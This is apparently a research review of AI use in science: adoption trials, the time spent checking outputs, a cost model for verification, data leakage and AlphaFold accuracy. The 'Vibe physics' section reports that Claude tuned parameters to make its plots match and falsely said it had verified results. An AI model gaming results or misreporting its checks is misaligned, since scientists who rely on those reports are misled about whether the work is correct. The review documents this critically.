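Randomised trials avoid the selection problem because chance decides who gets AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a worldwide field experiment in which some authors received AI-generated criticism of their manuscripts. The criticism led them to make substantive revisions and made them more likely to use AI tools afterwards. So some scientists had been holding back because they lacked experience with AI, as the adoption view predicts. But criticism of one's own paper is unusually easy to check, since an author already knows the paper well, so the result might not carry over to an unfamiliar statistical analysis.

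Anthropic's trial, which gave social scientists free access to Claude Code, comes closer to testing whether wider use leads to more science. After six months, Anthropic found that researchers with access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

In Anthropic's earlier survey, researchers who had chosen to use coding agents had started about 10% more empirical projects than similar colleagues and posted about 75% more working papers. The trial found a similar difference in new projects but none in papers, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would have been misleading. A likely explanation is that early adopters were already more productive.

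A social science paper can take years, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers after six months. The researchers may also have been slow to finish because they were checking the agent's work, or because writing and revising take as long as before. The trial doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that free access leads to more projects fairly quickly, while any gain in finished work takes longer.

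Software companies show more clearly what can happen after adoption. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that took up AI coding tools at different times, comparing those that had adopted with those that hadn't yet. Agents made coding more productive, but software output rose by less. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Reluctance can't explain the shortfall, because these firms had already adopted the tools. Programmers can often test their work within minutes, so the problem could be worse in sciences where a test takes months.

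### Reluctance or good judgement?

A scientist who doesn't use AI may dislike it, lack the means or skill to use it, or have correctly judged that checking its work would take too long. These reasons look the same from outside. Not using AI has sometimes been the right decision. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes trials in which coding assistants raised the number of tasks completed by about 26% among 4,867 professional developers, but slowed experienced developers working on familiar code by about 19% on average. The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and newer tools may have reversed it.

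Dislike alone can't explain much of the gap among Anthropic's social scientists, since most of those who did not use agents had tried AI in their research. Anthropic later found that scientists use Claude most for tasks it does well, which suggests that they choose sensibly. But this pattern could be partly habit. Scientists might have started using AI for writing and coding because everyone else did, and never tried it on anything else.

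Liao and colleagues provide some evidence that scientists use judgement when working with ChatGPT. Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This shows that they adjust to the difficulty of a request once they have made it, but it is weaker evidence about the requests they never make.

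Scientists may be choosing tasks that are easy to check as much as tasks that AI does well, which could also explain the link between use and capability. AI writes code well, but people can also test code quickly by running it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing tasks that AI does equally well but that differ in how hard they are to check. For example, if an agent translates an old script into a new programming language, scientists can check the translation against the old script's output, but they have no such output to check a new analysis against.

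A better trial would vary the barriers separately. The table gives the expected effect if each barrier were the only one. "Free checking" means someone competent, such as a statistician paid by the trial, checks the AI's work for the scientist.

| Reason for not using AI | Free access | Training in using AI | Free checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot afford or obtain it | Large rise in use | Little change | Little change |
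| Does not know how to use it | Little change | Large rise in use | Little change |
| Dislikes it or fears disapproval | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Thinks checking takes too long | Little change | Little change | Large rise in use |

The training would have to leave out methods of checking, or it would lower two barriers at once. The trial should also count findings that independent analysts can reproduce rather than papers. Free access raised AI use only modestly in the Claude Code trial, so lack of access probably held most participants back only a little. That trial did not offer help with checking, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap such help would close.

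Such trials are getting harder to run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began a new trial with software developers in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who gain most from AI stay away, a trial will underestimate the gain. A trial that gives extra help to people who rarely use AI would have less of this bias, because nobody has to give up AI to take part.

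Interviews can reveal reasons that a trial's designers haven't thought of. In Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, several of the 17 scientists interviewed said they check AI's answers against the original publications. They also worried about privacy, bias and who would answer for mistakes, and asked for training and clear guidelines. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach to future students. That reason would still apply if the subscription were free and checking took no effort.

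### The case for caution

The Nature comment extends the biologist's worry to science as a whole. Routine work alongside experienced colleagues teaches researchers a lot that no textbook contains, such as what reasonable data look like. If AI takes over that work, the next generation may not learn enough to supervise AI. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, by the astrophysicist Trotta (2026), begins with a colleague's boast of doing in a day what used to take three months. Trotta argues that scientists should restrain their use of AI because academia's purpose is to advance knowledge for humans.

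It isn't clear that junior researchers are already losing their places on research teams. Hao and colleagues found an average of 1.99 junior scientists on teams that wrote AI papers and 2.89 on other teams. But when Bianchini and colleagues compared AI and non-AI papers by the same scientists, the AI papers had slightly more first-time authors. The two studies define junior researchers differently. Both mostly cover work from before chatbots, so they provide little evidence about how coding agents will affect training.

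Rainey would reply to the case for caution that using AI too little also has drawbacks. He suggests that the main product of a quantitative project may be the process that leads from the data to the paper, which in political science typically takes 500 to 2,500 lines of code. Researchers should make reasonable decisions, ensure that the code carries them out, and document it so that others can check it. Handwritten code often falls short of these standards too. An agent could help by writing documentation and running extra tests that a busy researcher would skip. In Anthropic's trial, AI use increased most for robustness checks, which are a form of verification. However, an agent that misinterpreted the data in the main analysis may repeat the mistake when it runs the checks.

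The argument about training is harder to answer because the benefits of AI come now, while the loss of expertise would show up years later. If fewer scientists learn to recognise a bad result, checking will become slower and more expensive just as there is more to check. Supervisors could reduce this risk by having students do some analyses by hand before they use an agent, though this would slow the work in the short term.

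## How much of the time saved goes into checking?

Surveys suggest that most scientists who save time with AI still save a lot of time after checking its outputs. However, the surveys rely on scientists' own estimates and can include only the checking that scientists actually do, which may be less than the work needs.

### What scientists report

In Google's survey, Codreanu and colleagues found that AI saves scientists just under 7 hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time into more research. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. (An interview with Codreanu by Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, gives the first figure as 88%.)

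The study's abstract and introduction leave it unclear whether the 7 hours is the saving before or after checking. Most of the gain remains either way. If the figure is before checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of it on checking keeps 5.25 hours, and if it is after checking, the scientist keeps all 7.

The survey also implies a minimum for the average share of saved time that goes into checking. If everyone spent as little on checking as their answer allows, 46% of these scientists would spend a quarter of the time they save, 43% would spend a tenth and the rest would spend none, which averages about 16%. The true average is higher, but it's hard to say by how much, because "more than a quarter" could mean 30% or 90%.

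These percentages leave out scientists who save no time with AI. Some of them may save none because checking uses up all the time AI would otherwise save, so the survey could miss the people for whom checking is the biggest obstacle.

Checking also means different things in different fields. According to Gamble, scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share of their saved time on it, and for them it can mean a laboratory test. A biologist might have run the same test on a hypothesis of her own, so counting all checking time as extra work caused by AI would overstate the added work.

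OpenAI's survey of 251 scientists found a similar pattern. They estimated that AI lets them finish research tasks almost twice as fast, and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. But 许 reports that about 45% said the time they spend checking or correcting answers limits AI's value. AI can save time overall even when checking takes up some of the gain. If an analysis takes three hours with AI instead of six, and one of those three goes into checking, the scientist still saves three hours but would save more if the check were quicker.

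EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) notes that the scientists were estimating how long work of the same quality would have taken without AI, and that OpenAI had no comparison group. Because the question assumed equal quality, the answers should already include time spent checking, if the scientists remembered to count it. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimates, saying that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are especially bad at it. The criticism is fair, since all the respondents had applied for free access to ChatGPT, and it also applies to their views on checking.

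### Follow-up messages

Liao and colleagues found that scientists follow up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, but this doesn't mean that they check a third of the answers. Many follow-ups have little to do with whether an answer is correct. A scientist who asks for a shorter abstract is revising it, and one who asks what a term means may just want to learn it. Much of the checking also leaves no trace in the chat, because scientists can run the code, open the cited paper, redo a calculation by hand or ask a colleague.

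The follow-up rate also doesn't measure time spent checking. "Are you sure?" counts as one follow-up, and so does a request sent after an afternoon of comparing results. A scientist who sends no follow-up may have checked the answer carefully and found no problems, or may have copied it without reading it. The rate is better evidence that scientists stay involved than of how much effort they put into checking.

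### How scientists check code

Coding is a better area for studying how scientists check AI's outputs, because they use AI for it so much. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program, most of them at American universities. In July and August 2025, each researcher described one recent task, how they had used AI for it, and how they had decided the result was acceptable. Five kinds of task made up 76% of the accounts that the team could classify: handling data, making plots, debugging, mathematical or scientific computing, and statistical analysis.

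Just over half of the accounts (52.8%) mentioned running the code. The next most common checks were inspecting the output, reading the code and looking at plots. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, which are small programs that check the code's results against known answers, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

A script can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. For example, code that merges two sets of patient records might silently drop everyone with a missing age. The resulting average would look reasonable, and a researcher who didn't already know the right answer would have no reason to doubt it. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, scientists often write code to explore data or simulate things they can't observe, so they often don't know the right answer in advance.

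These figures probably understate how much the researchers checked. The team counted only what each account mentioned, so someone who wrote only about looking at a plot did not count as having run the code that drew it. The team also counted "tested" as running the code unless the account clearly described a set of automated tests. But even if the true rate of automated testing were three times the reported rate, it would still be below 10%.

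AI isn't to blame for all of this, since many scientists tested their software informally, or not at all, long before chatbots. The study cites a 2014 survey of British university researchers in which 56% developed their own software, and a fifth of those had no training in doing so. But scientists who wrote their own code at least knew what they meant each line to do, whereas those who now accept 200 lines from an AI system have to work this out afterwards.

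It is more worrying that the researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It depended more on their confidence in the AI tool and in themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced programmers did the opposite. If people stop checking once they feel sure, and that feeling doesn't depend on what they have checked, some will stop much too early.

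The study didn't measure how long checking took, but running a script and glancing at the output usually takes only a few minutes. Such habits would help explain why so many scientists report that checking adds only a modest amount of work.

### A physicist's record of errors

*Vibe physics* gives a much more detailed account of what thorough checking involves. In December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude through a particle physics calculation involving the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations fail at one point in the distribution of this number, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He chose the problem partly because he was confident that he could do it himself. He allowed himself only to give Claude written instructions, not to edit its files or paste in his own calculations.

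Within three days Claude produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional, and the plots matched what Schwartz expected. Then he read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree. Getting the results right took about another week. The table lists some of the errors.

| Error | How it came to light |
| --- | --- |
| Claude took the paper's central formula from a different physical system without adapting it, so every later result was wrong | Schwartz reviewed a revised draft, and then needed hours to confirm that this was the problem |
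| Claude left a large source of uncertainty out of a plot and smoothed the curve | Schwartz found it after Claude's own checks had stopped turning up mistakes |
| Formulas in the draft differed from those in Claude's notes | Schwartz told Claude to compare the draft with its notes, file by file |
| The equations and code contained various bugs | Schwartz named the field's standard cross-checks, and Claude carried out each one in about five minutes |
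| Some calculations lacked necessary terms | Schwartz went through the work himself after Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed them |

Correcting the central formula took very little work. Schwartz told Claude which part was wrong and asked it to derive that part again from first principles, which it did. Nearly all of the work was in finding the error, which even he didn't spot straight away. Claude could also do the cross-checks quickly, but couldn't identify which ones to do. Someone without Schwartz's training could have given the same instructions, but wouldn't have known that they were needed.

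Asking Claude to check its own work helped only partly. It sometimes reported that it had verified a result when it hadn't, and it tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz learned to repeat the request until it found no new ones. This is another reason not to treat follow-up messages as proof of checking, since a scientist can ask for a check, receive a reassuring answer and still have an unchecked result.

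The project took two weeks, 270 sessions with Claude, 110 drafts and between 50 and 60 hours of Schwartz's time. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. At 40 hours a week, three months is about 520 hours. Even if he spent all 60 hours checking, that would be about 12% of the time the work would have taken without AI, but it would also be all of the human work on the project. Whether the overhead looks small or enormous therefore depends on which of these totals it is compared with.

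This calculation is rough. Schwartz doesn't separate checking from other supervision, such as telling Claude to move the labels on a figure. His estimate that the work would have taken three to five months without AI is a guess, and he might not have worked on it full-time. On the other hand, his rule against editing files probably made the supervision slower than necessary, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than the Claude Opus 4.5 he used.

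The case is most useful as evidence about experts working on familiar problems. Schwartz picked a project suitable for a second-year graduate student because he could check every step. A student working alone might have stopped at the three-day draft, which would have seemed to save more time, but the paper would have been wrong.

Checking is easier when a trusted answer already exists. *Physics Is All You Need* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how a physicist supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions. The agent wrote about 2,100 lines of code for predicting how galaxies cluster. An established program already did this calculation, so the physicist could compare the two programs' results, which agreed to within about 1%. Even with this reference, the agent resolved only ten of the 15 recorded problems that called for supervision by itself.

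### When is AI worth the checking?

These cases suggest a fuller version of the rule that AI must save more time than checking and missed errors cost. All the times are in the same unit, such as minutes:

- *T* is the time the task takes by hand.
- *g* is the time spent giving the AI instructions.
- *c* is the time spent checking its output.
- *p* is the chance that the output is right.
- *d* is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one.
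- *L* is the time lost if an error gets through.

The scientist always pays *g* + *c*. With probability (1 − *p*)*d* the output is wrong and the check catches it, and the scientist then does the task by hand, which costs *T*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) the output is wrong and the check misses it, which costs *L*. On average, using AI saves time when

*g* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*dT* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* < *T*.

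In a hypothetical case, an analysis takes 120 minutes by hand. With AI, giving instructions takes 10 minutes and checking takes 30. The output is right 80% of the time, and the check catches 90% of errors. A caught error means redoing the analysis by hand, which adds 21.6 minutes on average. A missed error takes 600 minutes to fix because the scientist has to redo a day's work, which adds 12 minutes on average. The expected time with AI is 10 + 30 + 21.6 + 12 = 73.6 minutes, well below 120, so AI is worth using.

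If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes because it ruins a month-long experiment, the last term rises from 12 to 120 minutes and the total rises to 181.6. The scientist should do the analysis by hand, even though the AI is no less accurate and the check takes no longer. The two methods break even when a missed error wastes 2,920 minutes, or about 49 hours.

| Situation | Loss from a missed error | Expected cost of using AI | Worth using? |
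| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original check | 600 minutes | 73.6 minutes | Yes |
| No check at all | 600 minutes | 130 minutes | No |
| Original check | 6,000 minutes | 181.6 minutes | No |
| 60-minute check that catches 99% of errors | 6,000 minutes | 105.8 minutes | Yes |
| Original check, but the AI is right 95% of the time | 6,000 minutes | 75.4 minutes | Yes |

In this example, a more thorough check and a better model each bring the total below 120 minutes, and in that sense each makes AI worth using. The more thorough check also doubles the time spent on checking, which raises the overhead from 27% to 55% of the 110 minutes that AI saves before checking. A high overhead can therefore be a good sign, if it comes from scientists using AI safely on tasks they would otherwise have to do by hand.

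However, checking saves time on average only when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *T*). With the original figures, a missed error must waste more than about 287 minutes for checking to be worthwhile. A scientist who wants a rough plot for her own use, and would lose only ten minutes if it were wrong, is right not to spend half an hour checking it.

The rule underestimates the benefit of AI in two ways. It assumes that the scientist has to start again after catching an error, but Schwartz could often get a correction with a sentence or two. It also assumes that work done by hand contains no errors. Suppose scientists doing the analysis themselves make an undetected mistake 2% of the time. If a mistake wastes 6,000 minutes, the manual analysis takes 120 minutes of work plus an average of 120 minutes lost to mistakes, or 240 minutes in total. The expected time with AI rises too, because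 the scientist may make a mistake when redoing the work, but only to about 203 minutes. AI is then worth using even in the high-stakes case. So the argument for doing important work by hand depends on people being more reliable than AI and its checker together, which isn't true of every researcher or every task.

The rule also shows why the verification view could be right even if surveys find that checking takes up only a small part of the time AI saves. When scientists avoid using AI for a task because checking would take too long, that task adds nothing to the checking time they report. Checking could be the main reason they don't use AI for half of their work, and surveys would still find that it takes little of the time saved.

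### Too little checking

The other problem with the measured overhead is that some scientists check less than they should. In the earlier analysis, where a missed error adds 600 minutes, a scientist might spend only 5 minutes on a check that catches 30% of errors. Unless she notices a mistake, she will think she has spent 15 minutes on a two-hour task and saved 105. But her expected total is 106.2 minutes, an average saving of only about 14, compared with about 46 if she had done the 30-minute check. In a survey, she would report a larger saving and a smaller overhead than a colleague who did the longer check, although the colleague would save more time on average.

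Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, gives an example of an error that is easy to miss. He asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written, a qualitative study of poems about environmental change. The summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study had nothing to do with memory. He says he noticed only because the paper was his own. His remedy is to ask for the original source every time, which he says takes about two minutes.

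Some questions about a source take longer than that to answer. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 701 references that three AI tools from mid-2025 had suggested for eight projects. If human experts had not already found a reference, the researchers looked up its DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) and, if necessary, its link and title. These lookups are quick, and software could do most of them. But someone who knew the field still had to judge whether each paper was relevant, and the study classed 31% of Gemini's suggestions, or about 100 papers, as irrelevant.

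Scientists may also check AI output least where it is hardest to check. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rely on AI more when checking its output takes more effort. They also cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in an AI tool examined its output less. If scientists behave the same way, the measured time spent checking will fall furthest short of what is needed in the fields where verification is most difficult.

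Even a scientist who weighs the use of her time carefully can check too little for science as a whole. An undetected error might lose her 600 minutes and lose other laboratories that build on her result another 5,400 in total. Using AI then makes sense for her, because it takes an expected 73.6 minutes of her own time, although the expected total for everyone is 181.6 minutes. More training in using AI wouldn't remove this difference, because she has judged her own interests correctly. She would have a reason to check more if a journal or funder required it, or if errors did more damage to her reputation.

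Better measurements would cover errors as well as hours. Researchers could plant known mistakes in AI-written analyses, ask scientists to check them, and record how long each check takes and what share of the mistakes it catches. This would give estimates of *c* and *d* for different fields and kinds of task. Participants would probably check more carefully than usual because they would know they were in a study. To find out what happens in ordinary work, independent experts could recheck a random sample of AI outputs that scientists had already accepted.

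## What goes wrong when a prediction stands in for a measurement?

Rechecking a random sample of AI outputs is most useful when scientists treat the outputs as data. An ecologist might use a model to count trees in satellite images, or a political scientist might have a language model label thousands of speeches. They won't check every output by hand, because doing so would leave little reason to use the model.

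If a model's errors are equally likely in either direction, most of them cancel out in an average over 10,000 items. But if they tend in one direction, the average will be wrong, and a larger dataset will only make the researcher more confident in it. So a scientist needs to know how often the model is wrong and whether its errors tend in one direction. A published accuracy figure gives at most the error rate, and sometimes the figure itself is wrong.

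### Data leakage

Researchers usually estimate a model's accuracy by training it on part of their data and testing it on the rest. *Data leakage* makes the test too easy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data.

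Suppose a researcher has five tissue images from each of 200 patients and wants to predict from an image whether a tumour carries a certain mutation. She shuffles the 1,000 images and sets 200 aside for the test. Nearly every test image then comes from a patient who also has images in the training set. The model can score well by learning what is distinctive about each patient's tissue and whether that patient's tumour has the mutation. This doesn't work for new patients, so accuracy falls. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a real study of tissue images with this flaw. They also cite a study in which the inputs for predicting high blood pressure included whether the patient took drugs for it.

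Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields in 2023. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024. The list counts only known cases, so it is weak evidence of how common leakage is in science as a whole. Rates in individual reviews range from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in a review of legal prediction. Reviewers probably look hardest at fields where they already suspect trouble, but most read only the papers and not the code, so they miss some errors.

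The best-documented case is the prediction of civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four had leakage, the same four that claimed complex machine learning beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three papers. In the fourth, their advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC (the ranking measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

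All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals. According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers, so finding them meant going through the code and redoing the analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a check that takes less work, in which authors answer 21 questions about how they kept their test data separate and why each input is legitimate. They report that it would have exposed the leakage in all four papers. But the check works only if authors answer correctly, and nobody else can confirm their answers without the code and data.

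Two studies measured how much different kinds of data leakage matter by running the same analysis with and without a deliberate mistake. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) made 600 such comparisons on eight datasets, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 datasets.

| Mistake | Study | Average change in AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaling the inputs using all the data | Sharma | 0.000 |
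| Filling gaps with medians taken from all the data | Sharma | −0.001 |
| Leaving copies of test cases in the training data | Sharma | +0.015 |
| Choosing input variables with the help of the test answers | Sharma | +0.019 |
| Replacing categories with average outcomes that include the test answers | Sharma | +0.024 |
| Choosing among models by their test scores | Roth | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random runs | Roth | +0.045 |

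Roth points out that textbooks put the most emphasis on rescaling, the mistake that matters least. The harmful mistakes let the test answers influence the model or the choice of model, and they do more damage in small datasets. For example, the gain from picking a lucky run disappeared by about 5,000 rows. Choosing input variables made almost no difference in most of Roth's datasets, but it had a clear effect (+0.018) where there were many variables for the number of rows. This may explain why Sharma's result seems to disagree, since Sharma had added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset.

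The average rise of 0.02 to 0.045 probably understates the effect of leakage in published research, because it came from single, controlled mistakes in simple tables. Sharma warns that real leakage can combine several mistakes and have much larger effects, and the drop of 0.13 in the civil war paper is consistent with this. Leakage can also distort later work that builds on the affected papers. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, cites a 2025 study of psychiatric brain imaging that found leakage-prone methods were common enough to affect the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many papers.

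Even researchers who avoid leakage can overstate how well they know their model's accuracy. Roth tested the usual way of calculating a 95% confidence interval when researchers rotate which part of the data they test on. The intervals contained the right value only 55% of the time.

Leakage makes a model look more accurate than it is. It inflates the estimate of *p*, the chance that an output is right, in the rule for deciding whether AI is worth the checking. A scientist who trusts the inflated estimate will check too little.

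### New data that differ from the training data

A model can pass a clean test and still fail on new data. During training it learns whatever patterns help it predict, including accidental ones such as the look of a particular scanner's images. These patterns also hold in test data from the same source, so the test doesn't reveal that the model relies on them. At another hospital, the patterns may be missing or linked to different outcomes. Statisticians call this change in the data *distribution shift*.

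Kapoor and Narayanan describe models for detecting pneumonia that were trained on one hospital's images and did not work well on another's, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. When Pizzochero and Ratti tested a breast cancer network on data from a new source, its performance fell only modestly. A scientist can't tell how large the drop will be without some measured cases from the new source.

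Many drugs are small molecules, or *ligands*, that fit into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3 and several similar models predict the structure of the protein and ligand together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on 2,600 structures that laboratories released after the models' training data ended. All four did better the more a test case resembled something in the training data. They usually found the right pocket but had more trouble placing an unfamiliar ligand correctly inside it. A newer model, Boltz-2, was trained on more than 25,000 additional structures, which made more of the test cases familiar but did not seem to help with the unfamiliar ones.

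Škrinjar and colleagues also found that the usual rules for keeping test cases separate are too loose. Developers often count a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches any training protein, but proteins can differ that much and still have nearly the same pocket. *Cross-docking and redocking reveal distinct determinants of success* reports a more direct overlap, with 19 of the 22 test structures for one well-studied protein and 56 of the 69 for another already in AlphaFold 3's training data. A high score on such a test mainly shows that the model can reproduce structures from its training data.

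AlphaFold 3's success rate reaches 80.5% on a standard set of drug-like molecules. *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* found that it fell to 47.2%, or 17 out of 36, on fatty molecules bound to proteins that none of the tested models had seen in training. A chemist who expected four in five of these predictions to be right would have found that fewer than half were. The unfamiliar proteins may not explain the whole drop, since fatty molecules are often long and flexible and 36 cases is a small sample. AlphaFold 3 was still the most accurate of the tools compared.

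Some evidence is more encouraging. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three models on the enzyme Mac1, with ligands unlike those in the models' training data. The models put 90% to 92% of the ligands in the right area, compared with 80% for a traditional docking program. The study covers only one enzyme, and "the right area" is a looser standard than the one Škrinjar and colleagues used. But it shows that models can work on some new cases, and that they can do better than the older method.

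Researchers can detect some shifts in advance by splitting their data along the dimension where a shift might occur, for instance by training on earlier years and testing on later ones. Most split at random, which mixes old and new cases in both sets and hides the shift. In Roth's datasets with a real chronological order, random splitting overstated the AUC by 0.023 on average.

### Errors that depend on what is being studied

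Prediction errors are most deceptive when they are related to the quantity a scientist wants to measure. Such errors can produce a false finding even when the model is accurate overall and the data resemble its training data.

Suppose a political scientist asks a language model to mark the hostile speeches among 1,000 from each of two parties. In each party, 20% of the speeches are actually hostile. The model misses a tenth of the hostile speeches in both parties. It also wrongly marks 2% of Party A's harmless speeches as hostile, but 15% of Party B's, because Party B's politicians often use sarcasm and military metaphors.

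| | Party A | Party B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly hostile speeches | 200 | 200 |
| Hostile speeches the model marks | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless speeches the model marks | 16 | 120 |
| Total marked | 196 (19.6%) | 300 (30.0%) |

The model classifies about 91% of the speeches correctly, which most people would consider good. Yet the political scientist would report that Party B is 50% more hostile than Party A, when the two are equally hostile. This false difference would easily pass the usual significance test, because it is more than five times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate). Analyzing ten times as many speeches would make the false result look even more certain.

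Equal error rates would have been less harmful. If the model missed 10% of hostile speeches and wrongly marked 10% of harmless ones in both parties, true rates of 20% and 30% would show up as 26% and 34%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 8, but no gap would appear where none existed. Researchers therefore need the error rates for each group, because a language model's overall accuracy is not enough to tell whether its labels are safe to use in a comparison.

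The same problem could affect Anthropic's finding that scientists rarely use Claude for ideas, since its classifier may have labelled some sessions about ideas as data analysis. If computer scientists develop ideas differently from chemists, the error could also distort comparisons between fields.

Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, which biologists call *disordered*, but AlphaFold sometimes predicts spirals there. In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) looked at 273 proteins whose disordered parts are known from experiments but whose structures nobody has measured. In some groups of these proteins, AlphaFold gave a regular structure to as much as 80% of the disordered part. The review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* cites a figure of 22% for AlphaFold 3 in some cases.

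A biologist who used these predictions would underestimate how much human protein is disordered, because the model misses some of the disorder. If the true share were 35% and the model missed 22% of it, with no errors in the other direction, the estimate would be about 27%. The biologist would also underestimate differences between species, since the model would miss more disorder in species that have more of it.

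### How accurate is AlphaFold?

AlphaFold is one of the strongest cases for using predictions in place of measurements, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than most models. It still makes more errors than its reputation suggests.

To measure a protein's structure, crystallographers usually fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out a *density map*, which shows where the electrons are. They then fit a model of the atoms to the map and deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared 102 AlphaFold predictions directly with density maps. They made the maps without using the deposited models, so the maps could not favour those models. They started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias would probably favour AlphaFold.

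The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited models. Part of the gap came from distortion, in which each region has about the right shape but regions far apart are slightly out of place relative to each other. When Terwilliger and colleagues bent the predictions to remove this distortion, the correlation rose to 0.67, so most of the gap remained.

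AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a protein a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Terwilliger and colleagues compared these scores with the actual errors in AlphaFold's predictions, measured in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

| Confidence score | Typical (median) error | Share with an error above 2 Å |
| --- | --- | --- |
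| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two measurements of the same protein in different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row matters because proteins are flexible, and even two good measurements of the same protein differ. AlphaFold's most confident predictions are about twice as far from a measurement as a second measurement would be. An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison of distantly related proteins, but it can ruin an attempt to fit a drug into a pocket.

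The table also shows how to read the confidence scores. They are informative, since errors grow steadily as confidence falls. Google DeepMind's own tests found that the scores are as likely to be too low as too high, and that they have a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy. But a score above 90 doesn't guarantee that any particular amino acid is in the right place. In a protein with 300 amino acids that all score above 90, one would expect about 30 to be off by more than 2 Å. The scores also describe local shape only, so two halves of a protein can both score highly and still sit at the wrong angle to each other. (AlphaFold provides a separate estimate for this.)

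The errors also occur in important parts of the proteins. Terwilliger and colleagues checked the 733 amino acids that the original papers on these proteins had mentioned by name, usually because of what they do. In 7% of them, the same rate as for all amino acids, the predicted side chain, the part that sticks out from the protein's backbone, clearly contradicted the map.

The study is limited to an older version of AlphaFold and to proteins that were relatively hard to measure. But the sample was easy in another way, because 86% of its amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

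Later work has found errors that the confidence scores miss. Sarti and Cazals built a second score, based on how tightly each part of a protein is packed, and applied it to AlphaFold's predictions for 23,393 human proteins. In 15.8% of the predictions, at least a tenth of the amino acids had high confidence from AlphaFold but counted as physically implausible on the new score. Most of these amino acids were in long, bent spirals. The 15.8% figure shouldn't be taken as an error rate, because it measures disagreement between two models, and Sarti and Cazals say they could not calculate their score's accuracy. The disagreements show where a biologist should look more carefully, and standard quality checks had flagged few of these cases.

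Scientists can also misread the scores by treating them as probabilities. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, studied a score between 0 and 1 that AlphaFold gives to predictions of how two or more proteins fit together. A score of 0.8 can't be read as an 80% chance that the prediction is good, because that chance depends on the standard for "good". Among predictions picked by the same cutoff, many will be acceptable and fewer will be excellent, so one number can't represent both proportions.

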